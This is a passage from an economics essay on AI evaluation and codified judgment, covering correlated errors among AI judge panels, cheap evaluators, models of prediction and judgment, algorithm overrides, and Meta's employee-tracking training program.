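Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct. The models' average correlation, φ, was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind would not help much, because the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

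The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent evaluators with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors, and asking them to reason step by step increased it.

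Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on this task and two similar ones, so people also share mistakes, but fewer than the models do.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that newer models are more accurate but share more of their remaining errors. The table shows some of their results from a test where evaluators had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

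| Panel | Average accuracy of each evaluator | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The number of independent votes a panel is worth is a poor guide to which panel to use. The three frontier models were worth the fewest votes, but their majority verdict was the most accurate. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the frontier models were less accurate, and the mixed panel beat them by 71.3% to 68.0%.

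Correlation between evaluators' errors matters more for how confident a firm should be in a result. Suppose ten evaluators compare two chatbots on 100 questions. A test that treats their verdicts as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence will exaggerate the certainty, because there are only 100 questions and the evaluators tend to get the same ones wrong. In up to 28% of the comparisons Hossain and colleagues simulated, such a test found a significant difference when a test that counted each question once did not. They recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to identify the mistakes evaluators share.

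### What happens when evaluation is cheap

AI models can now check things against written criteria very cheaply. TypeSafe AI, which makes Jev, charges $0.042 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and nothing for output. The company's founder, Almeida (2026), claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that it responds within half a second and gives well-calibrated probabilities. A software developer who writes as paddo (2026) points out in *The Thirty-Cent Judge* that the company's launch tests measured agreement with other AI models rather than correctness, and that the company had published no data on calibration.

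The same developer had a backlog of 9,081 uncertain product matches that no human was ever going to review. Jev evaluated them all in 13 minutes for 32 cents, and about a fifth were good enough to publish.

In his paper on Jev, Hill conjectures that this will happen widely. The company named the model after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who observed that using coal more efficiently could increase the total amount burned. Hill suggests that, similarly, a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might check all of them, or assess each proposal on twenty criteria instead of three. He expects this only if the firm has many things it would have liked to check, and if other costs, such as preparing evidence and handling exceptions, don't outweigh the savings. He offers this as a hypothesis to test, and one developer's queue is only anecdotal evidence for it.

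Some early uses replace one model with a cheaper one. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the recruitment company Jack & Jill uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each job and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. TypeSafe reports that this cut the cost per job from about $4.56 to $0.54. In its figures, Jev's shortlists included 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, compared with 93.9% for the previous model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Managers can presumably ask to meet only candidates they have heard of, so these figures mostly leave out good candidates whom both models rejected.

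Hill points out that cheap evaluation could also give people more work. Suppose a bank's analysts used to check 1,000 of every 10,000 payments. If an AI evaluator checks all 10,000 and refers 15% to the analysts, they have 1,500 to check. If it refers 5%, they have 500.

### Is judgment becoming scarce or abundant?

Writers disagree about whether AI makes judgment scarce or abundant, partly because they use "judgment" for different activities. Hill compares several of these accounts. Cao, Zhu, Shen and Xiao (2026) argue that AI has made plausible memos, plans and code abundant while the capacity to evaluate them has stayed scarce. Fahn and Li make a similar argument about an "evaluation tax". They say a polished document used to be some evidence of careful work, and now someone has to check it.

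In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) disputes the claim by Agrawal and colleagues that judgment remains scarce, because AI models that rank job applications or write peer reviews now produce "competent-looking judgment" at almost no cost. Lovén argues that four other things become scarce: verified claims, the legitimacy to make decisions that others accept, reliable records of where a piece of work came from, and a community's tolerance for delegating its thinking to machines. He suggests measuring this tolerance by how many people choose a human-only alternative when an institution offers one.

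West and Cosimano (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They define judgment as taking responsibility for an action whose results nobody can know in advance, and they expect it to become relatively scarcer as prediction gets easier. Hill argues that all these accounts can be right, because checking can get easier while other parts of a decision stay difficult.

HealthBench supports this answer. Hundreds of physicians had to decide what a good response should contain, but applying their decisions now takes little effort. *Does the Citation Matter?* reused their rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, with GPT-4.1 checking 41,180 criteria. However, a grade that stays the same when a dose rises a hundredfold is also only "competent-looking".

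*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that in mathematics, where computers can check formal proofs very easily, experts' reading time becomes the limit. If the experts in a field have *H* hours and need *a* hours to audit one result, they can audit *H*/*a* results. With 1,000 hours and five hours per audit, they can audit 200, whether machines produce 300 proofs or 30,000. The paper asserts that nothing is pushing *a* toward zero. This may be too pessimistic, because AI can also help experts read, but they would then have to decide how far to trust it.

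Mistakes also cost money, even when evaluation is cheap. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that for important actions, such as signing contracts, the expected liability is far larger than the cost of computing and sets a lower limit on the cost of an automated decision. Jev evaluated each of the product matches for about 0.0035 cents. If 1% of its verdicts were wrong and each mistake cost a dollar, the mistakes would cost an average of one cent per match, about 280 times as much as the evaluation. A second evaluator would reduce that cost only if it caught mistakes that the first one missed.

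## When a firm gains by codifying judgment

Codifying judgment costs money at the start, while asking a person takes time in every case. A firm therefore gains from codifying only if the same kind of case comes up often enough. Agrawal and colleagues calculate the value of a person's thinking in their chapter on prediction, judgment and complexity. With one added cost, their model also shows how often a case must come up for the firm to gain from codifying.

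### What a person's judgment is worth

Suppose a bank's customers dispute charges on their cards. The bank can investigate, which is worth S = $60 for any kind of dispute, or refund the money immediately. An immediate refund is worth R = $100 if it is the right response to that kind of dispute and r = $0 if it isn't. Before anyone has thought about a kind of dispute, the chance that an immediate refund is right is v = 0.5. Refunding immediately is then worth $50 on average, so the bank investigates.

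A predictor can tell the bank what kind of dispute it has, such as a shop charging twice or a customer forgetting to cancel a subscription. Somebody still has to spend time working out whether that kind deserves an immediate refund. Write λ for the chance that a period of thought reveals the answer, and suppose that each period of delay multiplies the payoff by δ, a number below 1. Adding up the discounted chances of succeeding in the first period, the second and so on gives

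λ̂ = λ + (1 − λ)δλ + (1 − λ)²δ²λ + … = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

λ̂ measures the quality of judgment. If a day's thought has a 2 in 7 chance of success and a day's delay reduces the payoff by 10%, λ̂ is 0.8, so a person gets 80% of what instant judgment would be worth.

Instant judgment would be worth vR + (1 − v)S = $80, because the right answer is a $100 refund half the time and a $60 investigation the other half. Thinking is worthwhile when λ̂ times this amount is at least S, which means

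λ̂ ≥ S / (vR + (1 − v)S) = 60/80 = 0.75

At λ̂ = 0.8, a dispute that a person judges is worth $64, or $4 more than investigating automatically.

### When the cost of codifying pays off

A program that already contains the answer requires no deliberation, so it earns the full $80, $16 more than the person. The paper doesn't estimate the cost of codifying judgment. Suppose it costs $40,000 to work out, program and test the right response to one kind of dispute. The bank recovers this after 40,000/16 = 2,500 disputes, which takes 250 days if that kind comes up ten times a day, but more than 200 years if it comes up once a month.

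Cheaper methods make it worthwhile to codify rarer cases. If an AI evaluator can apply a written criterion that costs $400 to draft and test, the bank recovers the money after only 25 disputes.

The $80 figure holds only if the program is always right. When it is wrong, it either refunds when it should have investigated, which is worth $0, or investigates when it should have refunded, which is worth $60. If both errors are equally common, a wrong answer is worth $30 on average. A program that is right 90% of the time earns 0.9 × $80 + 0.1 × $30 = $75, which raises the break-even point to about 3,640 disputes. Below 68% accuracy it earns less than the person, so the bank shouldn't use it even if it is free. Payoffs also change, and if the bank has to redo the work every 2,000 disputes, it never recovers the $40,000.

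The baseline model also assumes that people forget what they have worked out as soon as they act on it, and start again with the next case. A real clerk who has decided that double charges deserve an immediate refund will remember this next time, so a program saves little thinking time. It still saves the clerk's wages, which the model leaves out. The $16 is therefore more plausible for cases that need fresh thought each time than for ones an experienced clerk handles from memory.

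### Three bands of cases

The same quantities put a value on Agrawal and colleagues' suggestion that machines will take the most common and the rarest cases and leave those in between to people. Number the states of the world from the most common to the rarest. The firm has programmed states 1 to k. A machine can recognize states k + 1 to m, but people judge them, and the remaining states get the safe default. With μᵢ for the probability of state i, the average payoff is

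(vR + (1 − v)S) × (μ₁ + … + μₖ) + λ̂(vR + (1 − v)S) × (μₖ₊₁ + … + μₘ) + S × (μₘ₊₁ + … + μ_N)

Suppose that out of 1,000 disputes, the bank has programmed responses to 700, leaves 200 to people and can't identify the other 100. It earns 700 × $80 + 200 × $64 + 100 × $60 = $74,800. A machine can also handle the last 100, since the default response, "investigate", is easy to program. If nobody knows how to improve on that default, people have no advantage over the machine in those disputes. The paper uses this to question the assumption, which it attributes to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, that people keep their advantage in the most complex tasks.

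A better predictor that identifies 50 of the last 100 disputes adds 50 × $4 = $200 if people judge them, but 50 × $20 = $1,000 if the bank has already codified the right response. So a firm that plans to improve its predictions has more reason to codify its judgment. The better predictor also gives people new cases to judge, and the authors suggest that firms could study those judgments and program them too, so people could have more work at first and less later.

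### When prediction makes judgment more valuable

Prediction and judgment can be complements, where having more of one makes the other more valuable, or substitutes, where having more of one makes the other less valuable.

Suppose there are only two kinds of dispute, equally common. Without a predictor, the bank has to treat both the same way. One strategy is to think about the first kind and, if a refund is right for it, refund everything. Another is to think about the second kind as well, and refund everything only if a refund is right for both. With a predictor, a person has to think only about the kind that has arisen. The table shows the payoff per dispute when the bank uses the best strategy.

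| λ̂ | With prediction | Without prediction | Value of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | $60.00 | $60.00 | $0 |
| 0.80 | $64.00 | $60.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.94 | $75.20 | $63.54 | $11.66 |
| 1.00 | $80.00 | $70.00 | $10.00 |

Below 0.75, nobody thinks about the disputes and prediction is useless. From there to about 0.94, better judgment makes prediction more valuable. Above that, people can easily think through both kinds of dispute in advance, so they have less need for a machine to predict which kind they face. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult. Under their proposition, the two also become substitutes when judgment is very easy.

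The kind of judgment matters too. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal and colleagues distinguish people who spot hidden opportunities from people who spot hidden costs. Suppose an immediate refund is worth $100 if the customer is honest and $0 if not, and half of customers are honest. Occasionally a refund is worth $50 more than it seems, perhaps because the customer is about to move a large deposit to the bank. Just as often it is worth $50 less, perhaps because it sets an expensive precedent.

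Without a predictor, the bank investigates everyone. If an employee notices the deposit, the bank gives a refund instead, because a refund is now worth 0.5 × $150 = $75 on average, $15 more than investigating. Noticing the precedent doesn't change the decision, because the bank wasn't going to give a refund anyway. With a predictor that identifies honest customers, the bank refunds them by default, so noticing the deposit no longer matters. Noticing the precedent now gains the bank $10, because investigating is worth $60 and a refund is worth only $50.

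Better prediction thus favors people who know when to turn down a risk. For someone equally good at spotting good and bad risks, judgment and prediction are complements only if S − r > 2(R − S), meaning that a bad risk loses more than twice what a good one gains. In the bank's case, S − r is 60 and 2(R − S) is 80, so people with both skills become less valuable as its predictions improve. A firm that is buying a good predictor may therefore preserve the wrong skill if it codifies the judgment of its best deal-finders.

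### Learning what to codify

*Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) drops the assumption that people forget, so they retain the payoffs they learn from experience. But they can learn what a refund is worth for a certain kind of dispute only if they know which kind they are dealing with, so a predictor helps them acquire judgment as well as use it.

Once the bank has learned the payoffs for both kinds of dispute, it may no longer need the predictor. There is a one in four chance that refunds are right for both kinds and a one in four chance that they are right for neither. In either case, the bank can codify its judgment as a rule with no exceptions. Otherwise, the predictor is still worth $20 per dispute, because the bank earns $80 with it and $60 without it. In general, a share 2v(1 − v) of users still need predictions, and this share is never more than half.

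This makes AI predictions awkward to sell by subscription. A customer who has learned that the safe action is right in one state has less to look forward to than one who has had good news. Agrawal and colleagues find that if future income matters enough to the seller, it does best to keep even these customers, by charging

p = λ(R − S) / (2[λ + 4(1 − δ)])

With λ = 0.3 and δ = 0.95, the price is $12, well below the $20 that some experienced users would pay. Firms that expect to end up with a simple rule can therefore use a predictor cheaply while they learn it.

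The bank can also experiment by giving immediate refunds to see how they turn out. The first trial for each kind of dispute costs $60 − $50 = $10 on average. If the bank tries refunds often enough, it can even find a rule that suits both kinds of dispute without a predictor.

### Judgment that has to be fixed in advance

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal and colleagues) finds that an AI tool is usually, but not always, worth more to people who are good at judging payoffs. Suppose a tool raises a doctor's diagnostic accuracy from 70% to 90%, and treating the right disease is worth $100 while treating the wrong one costs $50. The tool adds 0.2 × $150 = $30 per patient for a doctor who always knows how to treat the diagnosed disease, but only $15 for one who knows half the time.

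The exception arises because people try less hard when they have a tool. In the general model, their effort may fall so much that they succeed less often than before. The tool can still be worth having because it saves effort, but in that case it is worth less to people with good payoff judgment, who lose more from a wrong diagnosis.

There is little evidence that separates these skills. The authors cite a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen students in a debating competition. The tool helped weaker debaters to be clearer, and stronger ones to be more credible and better at refuting opponents. The authors take this as a sign that the tool replaced skill in putting arguments into words but made judgment more valuable, though the debate scores could be interpreted in other ways.

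The paper also compares a person using a tool with a fully automated system, under the assumption that judgment fixed in advance is never better than a person's judgment on the spot. Small losses can add up when work proceeds in rounds. Suppose a designer has an 80% chance of spotting an improvement in each round and stops after failing to find one. The designer makes 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 improvements on average. A system that is 90% as good at spotting them has a 72% chance each round and makes 0.72/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 2.6 on average. If the designer's improvements are worth $42 each after costs, the system's must be worth more than $65 each for automation to pay. The system may also be worse at choosing what to do with an improvement, which would make that figure harder to reach.

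Better tools can therefore make full automation less attractive, which the paper calls a paradox. If a better tool raises the designer's earnings to $60 per improvement, the automated system has to earn more than $93. The paper suggests that this helps explain why automation has succeeded in tasks with few, stable judgments, such as detecting financial fraud, and made less progress in medical diagnosis and strategic planning.

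However, the argument holds the automated system constant while the tool improves. In practice, both often depend on the same AI models. A system that is 98% as good as the designer at spotting improvements would make about 3.6 of them, and at the original $42, each would need to earn only about $46. Developers can also update a system's judgment by retraining it on new decisions or rewriting its criteria. Catalini and colleagues expect AI agents to work out the best action in new situations, which amounts to predicting that this handicap will disappear.

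### Contracts and outside suppliers

A contract, like a program, specifies in advance what to do in each situation. The economist Jean Tirole gives the example of a rise in the price of oil, which anyone could foresee but the parties to a contract may not take the trouble to consider. If AI can reliably identify more situations, it becomes worthwhile to write more of them into contracts. But nobody can specify the right action beforehand for situations that need fresh judgment. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect firms to evaluate people who make such judgments more subjectively, and to rely more on long-term relationships than on measured targets.

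The same model bears on whether a firm should hire a contractor and which type of contract to use. Suppose the bank outsources its disputes, which come in 100 equally common kinds. Programmed rules cover 50 kinds, 20 need judgment, and the other 30 get the default. Across one dispute of each kind, judgment adds 20 × $4 = $80. If judgment costs the contractor $100 to provide, the bank does better with a fixed price, which gives the contractor no reason to provide it. If a better predictor raises the number of kinds that need judgment to 40, judgment adds $160, and the bank should switch to a cost-plus contract, which reimburses the contractor's costs. If the bank then writes rules for 30 of those 40 kinds, judgment adds only $40, and a fixed price is best again.

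The chapter is inconsistent about when the bank should bring the work in-house. In the algebra, the return to doing so rises with m, the number of states the machine can identify, and falls with k, the number the firm has programmed. In the closing paragraph on the subject, however, more programming leads to more in-house work. The reason given is that judgment costs more in-house, which could matter to a bank whose alternative is a cost-plus contract. The algebra fits the chapter's evidence better. Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman found in 2009 that airlines were more likely to own their regional partners on routes where bad weather often disrupted schedules, presumably because those routes needed more decisions that nobody could settle by contract.

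Firms can also buy judgment that a supplier has already codified. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast, Goldfarb warns that a firm choosing an AI vendor hands over part of its understanding of what matters. He advises firms to decide which outcomes they want before they meet vendors, because vendors will otherwise persuade them to want the outcomes their products deliver. He describes a manager at a large healthcare organization who used to build AI tools and now hears more than 20 sales pitches a week and picks one or two. Much of that manager's skill is knowing which decisions colleagues would be willing to give up.

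When firms buy codified judgment, the supplier can spread its cost over many customers. If 100 banks share the $40,000, each recovers its $400 share after 25 disputes. But all 100 then apply the same judgment, so a bank whose customers are unusual may lose more than $16 per dispute.

### Decisions that people stop watching

A manager with limited attention may hand decisions to a machine without explicitly deciding to. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal and colleagues model a person who becomes worse at spotting hidden costs as they monitor more kinds of decisions. The person does best by monitoring the kinds where judgment matters most and letting the machine's prediction determine the rest. The machine then has real authority over the decisions the person doesn't monitor.

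Suppose a bank manager is responsible for large loans and card disputes. Each month, ten loans have a hidden problem that would cost the bank $5,000 each, and ten disputes have one that would cost it $1,000 each. If the manager watches only the loans, they catch eight of the loan problems and save $40,000. If they watch both, they catch six of each and save $30,000 + $6,000 = $36,000. So the manager should ignore the disputes, even though watching them would improve some of the dispute decisions.

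So a bad automated decision doesn't show that the firm delegated too much, even if a person could easily have prevented it. Reviewers who look only at the disputes would find ten problems a month that nobody tried to catch, but would miss the two extra loan problems that the manager caught.

Higher stakes can lead people to delegate more. If the number of loan problems doubles, watching only the loans saves $80,000 and watching both saves $66,000, so the case for ignoring the disputes becomes stronger. As the environment becomes more complex, people may therefore control fewer kinds of decisions but judge each one more carefully. Better predictions also give the machine more authority, but only under some conditions, because they make it more valuable to spot hidden costs.

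### When the firm gains and others lose

The manager's choice is best for the bank, but it may be worse for everyone together if some of the costs fall on other people. Suppose each problem with a dispute also costs the customer $3,000, which the bank doesn't have to pay. With those losses included, watching both the loans and the disputes saves 6 × $5,000 + 6 × $4,000 = $54,000, compared with $40,000 for watching only the loans. The bank still delegates the disputes, so it delegates more than is best for everyone together. If it had to compensate its customers, it would have a reason to watch the disputes.

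Taxes and wages can distort the choice as well. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms automate more than is good for society. Tax systems often favor equipment and software over labor. Wages may also exceed what workers would produce in their next-best job, so a firm that replaces a worker saves more than society does. Acemoglu and Restrepo are particularly concerned about "so-so" technologies, which replace workers but hardly raise productivity.

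For example, suppose it costs a firm $10 in wages and $3 in payroll tax to have a person judge a case, and a program does it equally well for $11. The firm saves $2 by automating. But the tax was only a transfer to the government, so if the worker's time is worth $8 elsewhere, society spends $11 to free up $8 worth of labor, a net loss of $3.

Acemoglu, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others have called for AI that complements people instead of replacing them. In the podcast interview, Goldfarb replies that it isn't obvious this would be better for most workers. Computers and the internet complemented people who were good at abstract thinking and already well paid, and inequality grew. Automating what highly paid people do might help everyone else. If a machine handled diagnosis, someone with two to four years of training and a talent for dealing with patients might do much of the work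 that now requires ten years of study. Goldfarb admits this hasn't really happened yet.

His reply is a good objection to a general preference for augmentation, since the same machine replaces the doctor's skill and augments the less-trained worker's. But it doesn't answer the point about taxes. Taxing labor more heavily than software encourages firms to buy programs that cost more than they are worth, whoever uses them. Changing the taxes would be the more direct remedy, and it wouldn't require officials to decide which programs count as augmentation.

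Firms can also codify too little. If a program gives honest customers their money a week sooner, the customers benefit, but the bank may count only the gain from keeping the few who would otherwise have left.

### What happens when managers overrule a test

The models assume that a person's judgment, once reached, is right, but field studies of people who can overrule an algorithm suggest that it often isn't. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015; *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. Staff turnover was a serious problem. The firms paid for workers' first weeks of training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

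The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Because the firms introduced the test at different times in different places, the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. The test increased the time workers stayed by about 25%.

The researchers then measured how often managers overruled the ratings. For each person hired, they counted the better-rated applicants who were not hired. The exception rate is the total of these counts divided by the largest total possible. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Two greens are left without a job while a yellow is hired, so the total is two. If the manager had hired both yellows, all three greens would have counted once for each yellow, for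 a total of six. The exception rate is therefore 2/6, or 33%. The average rate across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even after Hoffman and colleagues accounted for the ratings of the applicants each manager had to choose from. If managers had made exceptions only because of something useful they learned in interviews, these hires should have been better, which suggests that some exceptions came from bias or mistakes. The researchers also checked whether these managers were choosing more productive workers who would leave sooner, and found no sign of this at the firms that recorded output per hour.

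The study has two main weaknesses. First, the firms did not assign discretion at random, and the data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks like one who preferred yellows. Second, the study measures success mainly by how long people stay, a reasonable proxy in jobs like these but a poor one for choosing a research director. Even for these firms, the result doesn't mean that every exception was a mistake. Later theoretical work by Alex Frankel shows that limiting the number of exceptions, rather than forbidding them, is sometimes the best policy.

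Later studies also find that overruling a program does harm on average but helps in some cases. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a program that decided which products to stock. Their overrides reduced profits by nearly 6% overall, but raised them for products whose sales were still growing. This roughly matches the three bands, since a program has little past data on a new product and a merchant may know something about it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

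These results matter for firms that want to codify judgment by recording what people do. Agrawal and colleagues point out that whenever a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the machine gains an example to learn from. With enough examples, it can predict the objection, and prediction replaces judgment. Goldfarb says in the interview that this is possible in principle, but there may never be enough data and people's tastes change. Rare events, privacy and the need for people willing to provide examples also limit how many are available.

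The field studies also suggest that many of the examples may be bad. A bank that trained a program on every override would teach it the errors of the 90% along with the insights of the 10%. It would do better to check first whose overrides led to good results, then train the program on those people's decisions. For disputes, it could compare the outcomes of each employee's refunds with those of similar cases that the program handled alone. As in the bail study, though, a good override could look like a mistake if it protected something missing from the records.

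## The people whose judgment is used for training

A bank that trains a program on its employees' best overrides needs those employees to keep overruling the program carefully. But doing so trains the program to make these decisions without them. Agrawal and colleagues raise this problem at the end of *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*.

A designer can speed up the teaching by having the program make more predictions, which gives employees more to object to. But a program that recommends refunds for honest customers will mostly collect reasons against refunds, because employees don't need to overrule it when they see another reason to give one. For the program to learn the reasons in favor too, the designer sometimes has to let employees decide without seeing its prediction.

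Rare events limit this kind of learning. Suppose employees handle 10,000 disputes a year, 50 of which would set an expensive precedent, and they catch 40 of those. A program that needs 200 caught cases to learn from will have them in five years. If the problem comes up only once a year, the program will need at least 200 years. Privacy is another limit, because people may refuse to give a machine the information it would need. The last limit the paper describes is the need for "a willing human trainer", since workers have a reason to sabotage training that is meant to replace them.

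### When sabotage would work

The paper doesn't model sabotage, but the damage would probably depend on how many people supply the examples. If 100 clerks handle the same disputes and one of them starts overruling the program at random, only 1% of the examples are affected, and training will mostly average them out. That clerk also has little reason to cheat, because one clerk's honest work does little to bring the replacement closer. But the one employee who handles disputes over dead customers' accounts supplies all the examples of those disputes and could spoil them all. Unwilling trainers are therefore most troublesome in the unusual cases where examples are already scarce.

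The bank could try to pay clerks to cooperate. If a clerk earns $50,000 and could earn $42,000 elsewhere, losing the job costs the clerk $8,000 a year. If the program saves the bank $20,000 a year for each clerk it replaces, the bank could pay the clerk $10,000 a year afterward and both would gain. But once the bank has the examples, it no longer needs the clerk, so the clerk would want the promise in a contract. The bank would want proof that the clerk had produced the examples carefully, which is hard to get without checking them.

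### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta tried to collect such examples from its own staff. In April 2026 it told US employees that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and to take occasional screenshots. Paul and Horwitz (2026), who saw the internal memos for Reuters, report that Meta wanted to improve its models at tasks they still did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesperson said that Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance.

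When an employee asked about opting out of the tracking, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that there was no way to do so on a work laptop. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) quotes the exchange, which The Verge reported. Bosworth had also described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees "direct, review and help them improve". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* notes that Meta excluded its European staff, whom privacy and labor laws protect from such tracking. In the same week, Meta announced it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people.

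Employees had some reason to be suspicious. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* cites a Reuters investigation into a plan at Meta to shrink many teams by 60% through layoffs and transfers, on the assumption that AI would let the smaller teams do as much work. Meta carried out the May layoffs but called off planning for a second round in November.

The protests became visible in May, when flyers in several US offices called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", cited workers' legal right to organize and asked staff to sign a petition (TNW, 2026). In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some to request exemptions, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). By then, the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, according to a BBC report cited in Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes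 after they revolt* (2026).

On June 18, Meta discovered that employees across the company could open the recorded data. Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* reports that engineers installed a fix within four hours, but it didn't work. On June 22 an engineer warned that the databases were still exposed, and Meta suspended the program. Tom's Hardware's *Meta pauses mandatory AI training program that tracked employee keystrokes* reports that Business Insider saw screenshots of the material, which included private conversations, transcripts and performance-related data. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had misused the access. Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president, said the company had "gathered sufficient data to assess the long-term value of the tool".

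In July, workers who were losing their jobs sued over the layoffs and questioned whether the recording program had played a part. HR Grapevine (2026) quotes Meta as saying that people, not AI, made the layoff decisions. In September, Business Insider reported that the program was still on hold and that the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta would make participation optional if it resumed the program, and that Meta has not said whether it used the data to train any model. Token Runner had found no further change by the end of October.

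The Meta case supports the idea that training needs willing people, though none of these reports describes the behavior the paper predicts, such as feeding false clicks to the software. Employees complained openly and together, which makes sense if one person's sabotage has almost no effect. Some concessions followed their petition, but a security failure stopped the recording.

### What a click records

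A log of clicks shows how someone did a task, but only indirectly why. Suppose a log shows that a bank's fraud analyst opened a payment, scrolled through the customer's history for 40 seconds and chose "refuse" from a menu. An AI agent can learn how to operate the bank's software from this log. But clicks, like any record of decisions, don't distinguish between the analyst's beliefs and payoffs.

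If screenshots add the amount, the country and the customer's history to the log of an analyst's decisions, the log has everything needed to fit a model of the analyst's judgment, as Goldberg did with clinicians. It still leaves out whatever happened away from the screen, such as a phone call in which the customer sounded frightened.

Meta's software collected content from people's screens, although Meta said it was interested in how people interact with computers, not in that content. Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the software covered more than 200 apps and websites and captured emails and messages that people outside the US sent to American colleagues. One employee examined the log files and found the software also had access to code changes, web addresses and copied text.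 She argued that this was enough for "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job", which could determine what to select and what to do next. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to discuss the details.

She seems right about what a company could try to build from such data, but that doesn't show that Meta intended to build it. Any gaps in the data would also limit the model. Employees could pause the recording during sensitive tasks, so the data might contain thousands of expense claims but very few decisions about a colleague's complaint.

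### A support tool trained on past conversations

The best evidence on what happens when a company records how its workers do their jobs and spreads their practices comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents, many of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a business software company.

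The tool used a version of GPT-3 that its developer had fine-tuned on the company's past conversations. The training data included whether each conversation had solved the problem, how long it took and whether the agent was a top performer, so the tool could learn what the best agents did differently. It suggested replies during a chat and linked to relevant technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

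The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents who didn't. The tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. For less skilled and less experienced agents, the gain was about 30%, and the quality of their work also improved. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

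Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. When the software failed, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned something from its suggestions. Customers were more polite to agents who had the software and less likely to ask for a manager.

The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which individual agents had seldom seen but which appeared often enough in the data for the tool to learn them. This weakens the limit on rare events. A problem that each agent sees twice a year will appear about 10,000 times a year in the records of 5,000 agents. The tool still can't learn problems that are rare across the whole company, though a supplier that combines several companies' records can learn some of those.

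These findings come from one company and one kind of work, and the tool used a model that is now very old. Agents also made the final decision about every reply, so the study doesn't measure what happens when the tool answers customers by itself.

### Who gains from the best agents' practice

The support agents wrote the original conversations as part of their ordinary work, before the company had the tool, so they had no reason to sabotage the training. Agents who know that their conversations will train the next version may have a reason, and so may Meta's employees, who heard about the recording and the layoffs in the same week.

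The top agents supplied the most valuable examples and gained the least from the tool. They could lose money if their bonuses depend on beating their colleagues. Suppose a top agent solves 3 problems an hour and a new agent solves 2, for an average of 2.5. If the tool raises the new agent to 2.6 and leaves the top agent at 3, the average becomes 2.8, and the top agent's lead over the average shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2.

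Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask how companies should pay workers for such data. The company paid its agents for the hours they spent writing the conversations, but it set those wages when a good reply helped only one customer. The same reply can now help thousands of other agents. But the top agents learned some of what they knew from the company's training, its documents and their colleagues, so it would be hard to say how much of the gain belongs to them.

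### The market for professional judgment

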